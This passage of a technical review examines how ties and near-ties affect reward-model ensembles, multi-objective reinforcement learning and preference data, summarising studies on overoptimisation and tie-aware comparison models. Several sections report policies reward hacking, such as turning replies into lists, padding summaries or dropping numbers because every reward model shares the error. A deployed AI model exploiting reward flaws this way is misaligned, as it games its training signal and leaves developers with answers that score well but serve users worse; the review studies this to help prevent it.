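| B, centred scores | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.17 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the first two rows, two of the three models prefer A, but the median favours B only because model 3 has the middle constant. Likewise, the minimum favours whichever answer the model with the lowest constant prefers. The constants don't affect which answer the mean favours, because they raise or lower both answers by the same amount.

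Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the constants during training by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair:

0.01 × (r(x, preferred) + r(x, rejected))²

This penalty pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero, as in the last two rows. The median is now higher for A. The minimum produces an exact tie, because each answer scores lower than the other under at least one model. The reward models for the factual task did not need the penalty, since labels on single examples already fix the level of the scores.

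Even once the scores are comparable, the rule for combining them can decide a near-tie. Suppose all five members of an ensemble give answer P a score of 1, and give answer Q scores of 2.5, 1, 1, 1 and 0.5.

| Rule | P | Q | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1.20 | Q |
| Median | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Minimum | 1 | 0.50 | P |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1 | 0.52 | P |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1 | 0.97 | P |

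Eisenstein and colleagues compared the first four rules. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared the mean, the minimum and a penalty on the variance. The last three rules in the table are conservative because they lower the score of an answer that only some members rate highly. This protects against one faulty member but can also reject a good answer that most members score too low.

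The choice of aggregation rule mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. With the largest Reddit models, ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds picked a summary that beat the starting policy's own from 88.3% of the time with the minimum rule to 90.0% with the mean.

### When ensembles help

Coste and colleagues report the most favourable results. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true value of each answer, so they could measure that value exactly. The large model labelled pairs of answers, and in some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then trained five small reward models on the labels. All five came from one pretrained model and differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data.

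When the policy picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles raised true value over a single reward model by about 30% without label noise and 70–75% with it. Neither conservative rule led to overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true value falls, but the mean did, only when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which clearly reduced performance. Ensembles of four or five reward models were enough.

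One reason for the mean's weakness is that the policy trained on it found answers that some members overrated. During reinforcement learning without label noise, the variance among the five scores almost tripled when the policy maximised their mean, but rose only slightly when the reward included a variance penalty.

With real human comparisons, Eisenstein and colleagues found smaller gains from ensembles and more failures. When reward models picked the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, a single large model's pick beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% for ensembles with different pretraining seeds. Ensembles hardly helped on the factual task. In reinforcement learning, a larger reward model was used to estimate true value. This estimate eventually fell for many single models and fine-tuning ensembles,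 and less often for pretraining ensembles. The larger model was trained on the same comparisons as these models and may have shared their errors. Evaluation by a separate language model that was not trained on those comparisons showed more reward hacking.

Different kinds of label error probably explain part of the contrast. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the errors had no common direction and averaging could cancel many of them. Human judges make systematic errors, such as slightly preferring longer summaries, and every reward model can learn them.

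Gleave and Irving found a clearer failure when they used disagreement between models to choose which comparisons people should label next. This method needs to distinguish ties from comparisons the models haven't learned to judge. If five models all give an answer a 50% chance of winning, people may be divided, and more labels will not change that. If some models give it 90% and others 10%, the existing data don't determine the prediction, and a new label would help. The average prediction is near 50% in both cases, so the method has to use the spread of predictions to tell them apart.

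In their experiment, the ensemble's spread was a poor guide to its error. Each member started from the same 417-million-parameter language model, with its own new final layer, and was trained on a different random half of the comparisons. Choosing 4,096 comparisons by the members' disagreement gave no better reward model than choosing them at random. When the researchers replaced the human labels with labels from a model whose exact probabilities they knew, the rank correlation between the spread and the actual error was at most 0.36. They suspected that the members were too alike because they shared a base model, and the later comparison of pretraining seeds supports this explanation.

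McKinney and colleagues studied much smaller networks, trained from scratch. Averaging five of them prevented the failures in the two-room environment because it lowered the spuriously high scores in the outer room. If the scores of 100 unfamiliar positions are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest averages about 2.5 for a single network and about 1.1 for the mean of five. A new agent that could earn 2 in the inner room would pursue a score of 2.5 but not one of 1.1. The ensemble left the original agent's performance almost unchanged, so testing only that agent would not have shown the benefit.

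These experiments suggest that ensembles help against errors that differ between their members. Random label noise and small networks trained from scratch produce many such errors, while fine-tuning one large pretrained model on human comparisons produces fewer.

### Ten scores for the same answer

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on about 50,000 preference pairs and scored answers from four parts of a standard benchmark. The variance among the ten scores for one answer was typically about 4, a standard deviation of 2. This spread is large, since under the Bradley-Terry model a gap of 2 between two answers means an 88% chance that the higher-scored one is preferred. The gap between the preferred and the rejected answer also varied substantially from model to model, so the models' scores differed by more than a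 constant. The study does not relate this variation to the size of the average gap.

The ten models were not fully independent, because they differed only in their final layers. The researchers trained one complete model based on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, then froze it and trained ten final layers side by side. The experiment therefore cannot show disagreement that comes from pretraining or from the rest of the network. Some of the measured spread may also be left over from initialisation, because at a learning rate of 0.00001 for about 2,000 steps, each weight can move by roughly 0.02 at most, which is about the size of a typical random starting weight.

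Banerjee and colleagues used the spread to make training more cautious. They multiplied the KL penalty for each answer by the variance of its scores. For two answers with the same variance σ², the optimum then changes their odds by a factor of

exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / (βσ²))

When β is 0.05 and the gap is 0.1, raising the variance from 1 to 4 reduces this factor from 7.4 to 1.6. The reference policy's probabilities therefore change little when the reward models disagree on the gap.

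When answers have different variances, the paper's formula divides each reward by its own variance, so the result depends on the arbitrary constant in the rewards. For example, if two answers have variances of 1 and 4 and both have a reward of 2, the formula favours the answer with the smaller variance. If both rewards are −2, it favours the other. This dependence disappears if the derivation requires from the start that probabilities add up to 1, as it did for the ordinary KL penalty.

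The researchers trained 80 small policies with the variance term and 80 without it, then scored them with a larger reward model. Of the policies trained without the term, 29% did worse than the reference policy, compared with 5% of those trained with it. Average performance was statistically the same, so the method reduced the risk of a bad result without improving the typical one.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) applies a stricter version to language models that grade answers against a rubric. It measures disagreement as the difference between the highest and lowest ratings, divided by the largest difference the scale allows. On a five-point scale, ratings of 2 and 5 give 0.75, and ratings of 3 and 4 give 0.25. If the result exceeds a threshold, the method treats the answer's reward as unreliable and replaces it with the group average, so the answer ties with the average and has an advantage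 of zero.

### One model that uses fewer features

A reward model can also represent uncertainty without an ensemble. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, calculate the reward as a sum over many learned features:

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

Here θ_k measures how strongly feature k is present in the answer, and Φ_k is the weight of that feature for all answers. Both are probability distributions over non-negative numbers, and training pushes most of them towards zero. If the weight of a misleading feature falls to zero, that feature stops affecting any score.

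The table compares the accuracy of reward models based on Gemma-2B and trained on 40,000 comparisons. The first row shows accuracy on familiar data, and the other rows show accuracy on different test sets.

| Test | Single standard model | Ensemble | Non-negative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training source | 68.8% | 69.9% | 74.2% |
| HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 72.2% | 83.6% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.1% | 75.2% |
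| RewardBench | 64.5% | 65.2% | 72.5% |

The ensemble improved on a single model by only one or two points, possibly because its members shared a preference for longer answers. On a test set in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, the standard model's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with length, compared with 0.12 for the non-negative model. If the preference for length comes from the shared training data, it would affect every member of an ensemble, and averaging would preserve it.

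The base model made an even larger difference. With Gemma 2 2B, a newer model of similar size, the standard reward model scored 75.7% on RewardBench, higher than the non-negative model in the table. The ensemble reached 77.8% and the non-negative model 79.7%.

### Preferences that come from the base model

A reward model starts as a language model, which can break the tie where the comparisons provide little information about which output is better. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used each model to score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

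Reward models based on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those based on Gemma gave them to words about relationships, such as "love". For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The original language models' probabilities for these words showed the same difference, even before any instruction training.

To rule out differences in training data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two models shrank for about the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Larger datasets narrowed it further, and removing most of it seemed to require more than about 100,000 comparisons. But reward models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both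 after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's reward models kept a striking difference after more than 630,000, although their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its preferences too.

Preferring "freedom" to "love" is harmless in itself, and the study measured one-word answers, not the behaviour of trained policies. But it does show that the base model can determine how a reward model ranks answers when tens of thousands of comparisons do not. Reward models in an ensemble built entirely on Llama would tend to rank such answers the same way, while those in an ensemble that mixed Llama and Gemma would disagree, which would alert the developer.

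The effect can also occur twice if the policy and the reward model start from the same language model. The reference policy already favours certain answers, and the reward model may then give those answers a higher reward. A KL penalty would preserve the reference policy's preference and would not correct the reward model's.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues identified several habits that the policy developed during reinforcement learning even when its reward came from an ensemble with different pretraining seeds:

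- Helpful replies turned into lists. About 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training, the share was about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training greatly exaggerated the preference.
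- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary with fewer claims contains fewer false ones.

In each case the members agreed that the habit improved the answer. The researchers suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data, but underestimate it far from that boundary, where all members can extend the same trend wrongly. Near-ties lie close to the boundary, so disagreement should be most informative about near-ties among familiar answers and least informative about the unfamiliar answers that a strongly optimised policy produces.

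Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the problem mathematically. Suppose J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance that remains in their mean score, and their average disagreement (the variance among the J scores), are

remaining error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

For five models this gives:

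| Correlation of errors | Error left in the mean | Disagreement | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% of σ² | 80% of σ² | 5 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 92% | 8% | 1.1 |

Disagreement is lowest in the last row, where the mean is least reliable. Adding members to the ensemble helps little, because with a correlation of 0.5 between members, even an unlimited number is only as good as two independent models.

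A developer also cannot tell from the scores which row applies. Suppose every reward model gives lists an extra point. Either lists really are worth a point more, or they are worth nothing extra and all the models share an error. The scores would be the same in both cases, so analyzing them cannot settle which is true. Afrin and Shihab prove this for any shared error that varies between answers. The developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a test that checks the answer directly. A single stronger judge is not enough, because its own random errors look the same as an error shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside checks of different kinds, whose errors are unlikely to coincide.

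An ensemble therefore exposes a tie only if its members break it differently. Five reward models that read code might rank patches A and B of the calendar program differently, which would prompt someone to look at both. If none of the five accounts for years outside the tests, they may all score the patches equally, and no rule for combining those scores will separate the two. If all five have learned to favour short code, they may all score the list of special years higher, and the developer will see a confident, unanimous preference for the patch that fails in 2028.

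## What happens to ties when a reward combines several objectives?

A single reward model already compresses many qualities into one score. Developers also do this explicitly, by scoring several objectives separately and then combining the scores. The list of separate scores is called a vector reward, and turning it into one number is called scalarisation. The most common method, linear scalarisation, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.

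Suppose a delivery robot can follow any of three policies, which earn these scores out of 10 for speed and for care with the parcels:

| (Speed, care) | Equal weights | Weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Equal weights, speed scores halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| (0, 10) | 5 | 4 | 5 |

With equal weights the policies tie at 5, so they look the same in a training log that keeps only the total. The fast, careless policy would rank first if the company later gave speed slightly more weight, but last if ice halved every speed score. The company could have predicted both results from the separate scores.

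Policies that differ in robustness can also earn the same total reward. The reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is 1.5 times its forward speed plus a bonus for not falling, minus a small control cost. Suppose the bonus is 1 per step and the control cost is negligible. A robot that leans forward at speed 2 earns 4 per step, or 2,000 if it falls after 500 steps. An upright robot at speed 2/3 earns 2 per step, or 2,000 if it lasts 1,000 steps. On a slippery floor, the leaning robot might fall after 100 steps and earn only 400, while the upright one does about as well as before.

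Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents on changed versions of Hopper. Some agents learned a range of policies with different weights on the objectives, and one ordinary agent learned from the fixed total. The researchers scored all of them by that total. Several multi-objective agents beat the ordinary agent by large margins in six test environments. The best policy on the normal floor leaned forward, while the best one on a slippery floor stayed upright. The ordinary agent had learned a single way of moving and failed in the harder conditions.

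This is evidence that keeping objectives separate can help when conditions change, but it does not measure how far tied policies diverge. Teoh and colleagues did not match the policies on training reward, and they chose the policy for each environment that scored best there. The multi-objective agents could also use torso height as an objective, which the fixed total leaves out. The shift was mild because training had varied the same physical settings. The multi-objective agents generalised poorly overall. On a measure where 1 means the best possible range of trade-offs in every environment, the leading algorithm scored 0.66 on a simple lunar lander, 0.56 on Hopper and 0.07 on Super Mario Bros.

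### When an agent learns the average of two tied outcomes

Some ways of combining objectives let a tie spoil an earlier decision. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate this in a small environment with three objectives. Their utility function reduces the three scores to a single number, twice the first minus the product of the other two. The agent first goes to state B or state C, then chooses one of two actions there.

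| Choice | Vector return | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| B, action 1 | (7, −1, −5) | 14 − 5 = 9 |
| B, action 2 | (7, −5, −1) | 14 − 5 = 9 |
| C, action 1 | (8, −3, −3) | 16 − 9 = 7 |
| C, action 2 | (0, −5, −5) | 0 − 25 = −25 |

The best plan is to go to B and take either action. The agent uses Q-learning, the value-based method behind DQN, but its estimate for each action is a vector. Every time it updates its estimate for going to B, it uses the vector of the action it would choose there next. If it breaks the tie at random, the estimate moves towards the average of the two vectors, (7, −3, −3). The utility of that average is 14 − 9 = 5, although no run ends that way. Going to C has a utility of 7, so the agent goes to C and gets 2 points less than the best plan would give. Vamplew and colleagues call this value function interference.

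This problem doesn't arise in ordinary reinforcement learning, because two tied actions have the same value, and so does their average. It doesn't arise with a linear utility either, because the weighted sum of an average equals the average of the weighted sums. For example, if utility were twice the first score plus the other two, both outcomes at B would be worth 8, and so would their average, (7, −3, −3). This equality can fail when the utility multiplies scores, because −1 times −5 is 5, but −3 times −3 is 9.

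A fixed tie-breaking rule should help, because the agent then always expects the same outcome at B. Vamplew and colleagues compared random choice with two such rules, always taking the lower-numbered of the tied actions and always taking the higher-numbered one. They ran 100 trials for each combination of learning rate and exploration rate. With the lower-numbered rule, the agent settled on C's 7-point outcome in 1,493 fewer trials than with random choice, a drop equal to almost 30% of all trials. With the higher-numbered rule, it did so in 1,385 fewer. The lower-numbered rule has a slight advantage because going to B is action 1 at the start. That could explain the difference of 108 trials, but over 90% of the improvement came from avoiding random choice.

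Random choice did most harm at middling learning rates. If a fraction x of the stored vector comes from one outcome at B and the rest from the other, its utility is

9 − 16x + 16x²

This is above 7 only when x is less than about 0.15 or more than about 0.85. With a low learning rate, an estimate near one end stays there after a single update. With a high rate it jumps to the other end, and with a rate near 0.5 it lands in the middle, where C looks better.

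The researchers also replaced the exact tie with a near-tie by lowering the first score of B's action 2 by 0.0001, while keeping random tie-breaking. Almost all trials then ended with the best policy, at every setting tested, even though the change has no bearing on whether B is better than C. The near-tie was less harmful here than the exact tie because the agent comes to choose the same action at B every time, so its estimate for going to B stops mixing two outcomes.

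Even with fixed rules, most or all trials still failed at some settings, ending at C. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that the agent's preferred action keeps changing early in training, while its estimates are still inaccurate, and that these changes mix the outcomes just as random choice does. The problem may be worse in larger systems, because policy churn often changes the preferred action in deep networks.

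Tie-breaking rules don't help when the randomness comes from the environment. In a second experiment, one action led to (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and the other always gave (8, −3, −3). At learning rates up to 0.7, all but one trial ended with the worse action. Whether this counts as a mistake depends on the designer's purpose. A patient cares about the outcome of her own treatment, so the utility of each outcome matters, and for the first action that is 9. A delivery company may care only about average time and fuel over many trips, so the utility of the average vector matters, and for the first action that is 5. An agent that learns the whole distribution of outcomes can calculate either utility.

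These experiments cover only training, in tiny environments where the agent keeps a separate table entry for every situation. They show that a tie can lead an agent to a worse policy under unchanged conditions, but not that tied policies diverge after a distribution shift.

### A second objective as a deliberate tie-breaker

A designer can rank objectives instead of adding them. Under a lexicographic order, the agent compares options on the first objective and uses the second only to break ties, much as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. The designer has therefore chosen the tie-breaker.

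Because learned values rarely tie exactly, a strict order would almost never reach the second objective. Suppose an agent estimates these values:

| Action | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.00 | 0 |
| B | 9.99 | 8 |

Under a strict order, the agent selects A and gives up 8 points on the second objective for a difference of 0.01 on the first, which may be only estimation error. The usual remedy is a slack, a margin within which the agent treats values as equal. With a slack of 0.05, every action worth at least 9.95 on the first objective remains eligible, and the agent picks B.

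A threshold also creates ties on purpose, by treating all values above a fixed level as equal. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, use a journey to show how a threshold differs from a slack. "At most 20% slower than the fastest route" is a slack, and "within 30 minutes" is a threshold.

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) build the slack into Q-learning. Their agent keeps the actions within the slack of the best on the first objective, then filters those by the second objective, and so on. It chooses at random among any that remain. They prove that the agent eventually learns a lexicographically optimal policy if the slack is smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' values. This presumably means the smallest difference above zero, which a designer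 seldom knows in advance. Read literally, the condition would rule out exact ties, since a tie makes the smallest difference zero, and without ties the second objective would never affect the choice.

A weaker guarantee holds for a slack of any size. With slack τ and discount factor γ, the agent's eventual loss on the first objective is at most

τ / (1 − γ)

For a slack of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 5, on a scale that runs to 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. A slack that looks negligible for one decision can therefore add up over a long task. But if the slack is too small, estimation error largely determines which actions fall within it, as happens when the estimates are off by 0.5 and the slack is 0.05.

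Skalse and colleagues tested their methods with safety as the first objective and performance as the second. In a cart-balancing task, their Q-learning agent was about as safe as the other safe methods and earned more reward. In a grid with unsafe squares, it was the safest agent but earned no reward. At a busy road junction, every method collided about as often as a driver acting at random, but learned to earn more reward. The researchers describe this as failing gracefully, which is less reassuring if the first objective is meant to prevent collisions. The agent may have been unable to tell which actions were safer, so they all looked nearly tied and it chose among them by the second objective.

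Thresholds can fail even when the estimates are exact. Tercan and Prabhu describe a maze in which the first objective is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid bad tiles. Suppose the goal's reward and the threshold are both 10. With discounting, only the final step into the goal is worth the full 10, so everywhere else the agent pursues the goal and ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action is worth 10, because the agent can always reach the goal later. Going now and waiting are then tied at every step, so the second objective decides, and the agent can avoid bad tiles by waiting forever. Their alternative adjusts the policy directly instead of learning action values. It found a policy with a 90% success rate in seven of ten runs in one maze and four of ten in another.

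Small errors matter most near a threshold. Vamplew and colleagues studied this with a submarine that can bring back more treasure by taking longer. They took the true returns of ten policies, added errors to imitate an agent's overestimates, and recorded which policy came first. When the limit is 13 time steps, a policy that collects 18.5 in treasure but takes 14 steps misses it and ranks eighth. Adding 2.5 to every score makes the policy appear to take 11.5 steps, and it moves to first place. If it had missed the limit by only 0.1, an error of 0.1 would have been enough.

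An equal error in every score never changes the ranking under a linear utility. Under the thresholded utility, even the smallest errors tested caused many wrong choices, and larger ones made almost every choice wrong. When the errors differed between policies, the linear utility also led to wrong choices, though far fewer than the thresholded one. A drawback of linear scoring is that only four of the ten policies can come first, whatever the weights.

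### Side effects as the second objective

A second objective can break ties in the main reward. The thermostat that earned the same reward at 69°F and 71°F would settle on 69°F if its second objective were saving fuel. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) gives priority to the assigned task, and the slack is the amount of task performance the agent may give up to avoid side effects. If the fastest delivery takes 10 minutes and the slack is 5 minutes, a robot may take up to 15 minutes to avoid driving over a flower bed.

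This works only if someone thinks of flower beds beforehand. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that designers often will not, so their agent learns the penalty during deployment, from human feedback or its own exploration. A related paper by the same researchers, *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (2020), reports success in three domains. Some of the harm may still happen before the agent learns the penalty.

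*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) tries to prevent side effects without requiring the designer to name them. It adds a reward for remaining able to complete other tasks later, averaged over every possible goal state. Suppose a robot can reach a door equally fast by two routes, one of which breaks a vase. That route makes every future task that needs an intact vase impossible, so the extra reward breaks the tie in favour of the other. The same reward could lead the robot to stop a person from eating her lunch, since eating is also irreversible. The method therefore counts only tasks that would still have been possible had the agent followed a default course, such as doing nothing.

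Attainable utility preservation, a similar method, uses randomly chosen reward functions as stand-ins for what people might want later. *Be Considerate* (2021) reports that a version with just one such function avoided side effects well in SafeLife, a more complicated test environment. Such results show that a general-purpose second objective can separate policies that do the main task equally well. But a count of side effects does not show how policies that tied in training behave once conditions change.

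### Several rewards for one language model

Developers of language models often combine a reward for correct answers with one for short answers. GRPO usually adds the rewards first and then compares the totals within a group of answers. If each reward is worth 1, a long correct answer and a short wrong one both total 1, so they receive the same advantage. *CorrGRPO* (2026) changes the scaling of the advantages but not the centred totals, so the two answers still tie.

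*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) standardises each reward within the group before adding them. This breaks many ties, though not always in the right direction. Suppose that four of eight answers are correct and seven are short. Because the group varies less in length than in correctness, dividing by the standard deviation makes shortness worth 2.83 and correctness worth 1.87, so a short wrong answer that would have tied with a long correct one now scores higher.

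Other ties remain under GDPO. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three answers each earn one point, two of them from the first reward and the third from the second. Their advantages are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second, so they cancel exactly when the rewards have equal weights. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives these answers non-zero advantages, which is true of each reward separately but not of the equally weighted sum.

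In practice, a model trained on several rewards tends to optimize the easier one. When Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with GDPO, the share of overlong answers on a hard mathematics test fell from 85.6% to 0.2%, and accuracy fell from 55.4% to 53.1%. Reducing the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong answers. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better, raising accuracy to 57.7% with 12.3% of answers overlong.

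That rule still leaves the length reward to decide among correct answers. If patches A and B of the calendar program both pass, a length reward can favour the list of special years because it is shorter. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, show that a trivial difference in length can lower a correct answer's score below that of a wrong answer in another group. If all eight answers in a group are correct and one has a length reward just 0.01 below the rest, that answer scores −2.47 after standardisation. In a group with four correct and four wrong answers, where every correct answer earns the full length reward, each wrong answer scores only −1.87.

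CONCUR adjusts the secondary scores so that they don't favour an answer with a lower main reward. It also makes them equal for all answers with the top main reward, so those answers stay tied. The table shows average benchmark scores for a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Treatment of secondary rewards | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Added as usual (GDPO) | 41.3 | 62.3 |
| Dropped | 49.2 | 57.0 |
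| CONCUR | 48.8 | 68.6 |

The gain in mathematics comes from keeping correct answers tied. The gain in writing comes mainly from the other rule, and was smaller when a different language model judged the texts. A rival method that ranked only the correct answers by the secondary reward scored lowest in mathematics of the seven alternatives tested on all three models. On one of the three models, dropping the secondary rewards altogether worked better than CONCUR for mathematics and code.

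*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the secondary reward break ties. Its formula shrinks the secondary advantage whenever it conflicts with the main one. If the main advantage is 0.5 and the secondary is −1, adding them gives −0.5 and discourages a good answer, while the formula gives about 0.02. When every answer ties on the main reward, the main advantage is zero and the formula returns the secondary advantage in full. If the secondary reward favors shorter answers, this is reasonable when the tied answers really are equally good and shorter is better, but risky when the main reward has missed a difference that correlates with length.

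The published comparisons do not show which choice is safer under new conditions. Leng et al. and Liu et al. both evaluate their models on standard benchmarks for the kinds of task used in training. Neither team tests conditions under which answers with equal main rewards start to differ in true value.

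## How do near-equal answers enter preference data and reward models?

When developers collect comparisons for a reward model, they usually ask annotators to pick a winner even if neither answer is better. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give an example from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of about 160,000 comparisons. A user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running interests the user. The other starts with "Sure" and asks what kind of program the user wants. The annotator chose the first.

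The dataset stores a choice between near-equal answers in the same form as a choice between a good answer and an insult. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(d), where d is the reward gap in favour of the chosen answer. The loss keeps falling as d grows, so each update on the pair widens the gap. The size of the update is proportional to 1 − σ(d), which is 0.5 when the model gives both answers the same reward and about 0.05 when the gap is 3. A tied pair therefore changes the model's weights about ten times as much as a pair it already separates well. Any feature that differs between the two answers can widen the gap, even the word "Sure" appearing in only one of them.

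One label is seldom enough to give a reward model a stable preference between two answers. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes ten reward models trained on the same comparisons in different orders. For the running question, the difference between the two answers' rewards averaged 0.0027 across the ten models, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so about half of models trained this way would favour each answer.

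### Small habits decide close calls

Suppose annotators judge quality with Bradley-Terry noise but also slightly prefer the longer answer, by 0.5 on the reward scale. If the shorter answer is better by D, they choose it with probability σ(D − 0.5).

| Quality gap D | Shorter answer chosen, no habit | With the habit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 3 | 95% | 92% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 98.9% |

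The habit of favoring longer answers changes about 12 labels in 100 when the answers are equally good, and fewer than one in 200 when the gap between them is 5. But the reward model can apply what it learns from the close pairs to every answer. With enough data, it would learn a bonus of 0.5 for the longer answer, which is enough to change the policy greatly when β is small.

Preference datasets favor agreement with the user less consistently than they favor length. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three preference datasets, including HH-RLHF. On average, preferred answers validated the user somewhat more than rejected ones, but the two answers in a pair were often equally validating. The difference varied between datasets and was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

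### Labels are less reliable when the gap is small

*Secrets of RLHF* used ten reward models to measure the average score gap between the answer the annotator chose and the one they rejected. GPT-4 agreed with the human label more often when this average was larger. The average lay between −0.6 and 2.94 for 83.6% of the comparisons. A negative value means that the models on average preferred the rejected answer.

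In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) deliberately built both clear and near-tied preference pairs. They had a language model write 32 translations of each Chinese sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The highest-scored and lowest-scored translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a near-tie. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, so an answer's implicit reward is β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

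A policy trained only on clear pairs favored the better translation by an average gap of 8.2 on new clear pairs, with a standard deviation of 12.0. On new near-ties, the average gap was 0.7 and the standard deviation 13.2. If the gaps were normally distributed, the policy would rank about 75% of the clear pairs and 52% of the near-ties correctly. Ignoring which translation it favored, its gaps were just as large on the near-ties, so it was often nearly certain even though it ranked only about half of them correctly.

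In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) link pairs of near-equal answers to a reward model's failure to learn human preferences. They compared two versions of a small open reward model, one trained without HH-RLHF and one trained with it. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each answer for helpfulness, harmlessness and 17 other features, such as eloquence and positive tone.

After training on HH-RLHF, the reward model ranked 74% of the dataset's pairs as the annotators had, up from 57% before training. It still gave the rejected answer a higher reward in the other 26%, including 8% that it had ranked correctly before training. In 73% of all pairs, GPT-4 Turbo gave both answers the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Revel and colleagues found that pairs of similar answers contributed to the failures. They suggest that people label such pairs inconsistently or that the reward model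 is too inaccurate to tell the answers apart.

Some failures probably reflect mistaken human labels. On pairs that both versions of the reward model ranked against the annotator, GPT-4 Turbo sided with the annotator only 34% of the time, compared with 86% on pairs that both versions ranked correctly. (These rates must exclude pairs on which it was indifferent, since it had a preference on only 27% of the data.)

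The researchers also had a language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping their meaning. Agreement with the annotators fell from 74% to 71%. Making the rejected answer sound more positive raised the odds of a new error by about 12%.

The 73% figure depends heavily on how the question is asked. Liu, Ge and Zhu asked two language models directly whether the two answers in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Llama 3 labeled 847 pairs as equally good and Qwen2 labeled 3,553, about 0.5% and 2% of the dataset. Coarse labels overstate the number of ties because two answers can both count as helpful even when one is clearly more helpful.

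### Giving "tie" a probability

Statisticians proposed ways to include ties in paired comparisons long before language models existed. The Rao-Kupper model of 1967 assumes that a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold, log θ:

P(1 wins) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + θe^(r₂))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)e^(r₁)e^(r₂) / [(e^(r₁) + θe^(r₂))(θe^(r₁) + e^(r₂))]

The Davidson model of 1970 makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

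P(1 wins) = e^(r₁) / S and P(tie) = 2ν√(e^(r₁)e^(r₂)) / S, where S = e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + 2ν√(e^(r₁)e^(r₂))

Both models reduce to Bradley-Terry when ties are impossible, at θ = 1 or ν = 0. Chen and colleagues set θ to 3 and ν to 1, so that equally good answers tie half the time. If answer 1's reward is higher by 1, its chance of winning under the Rao-Kupper model is 2.718 / (2.718 + 3) = 47.5%. Answer 2 wins 10.9% of the time, and they tie 41.5% of the time.

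| Reward gap | Rao-Kupper: better answer wins | Rao-Kupper: tie | Davidson: better answer wins | Davidson: tie |
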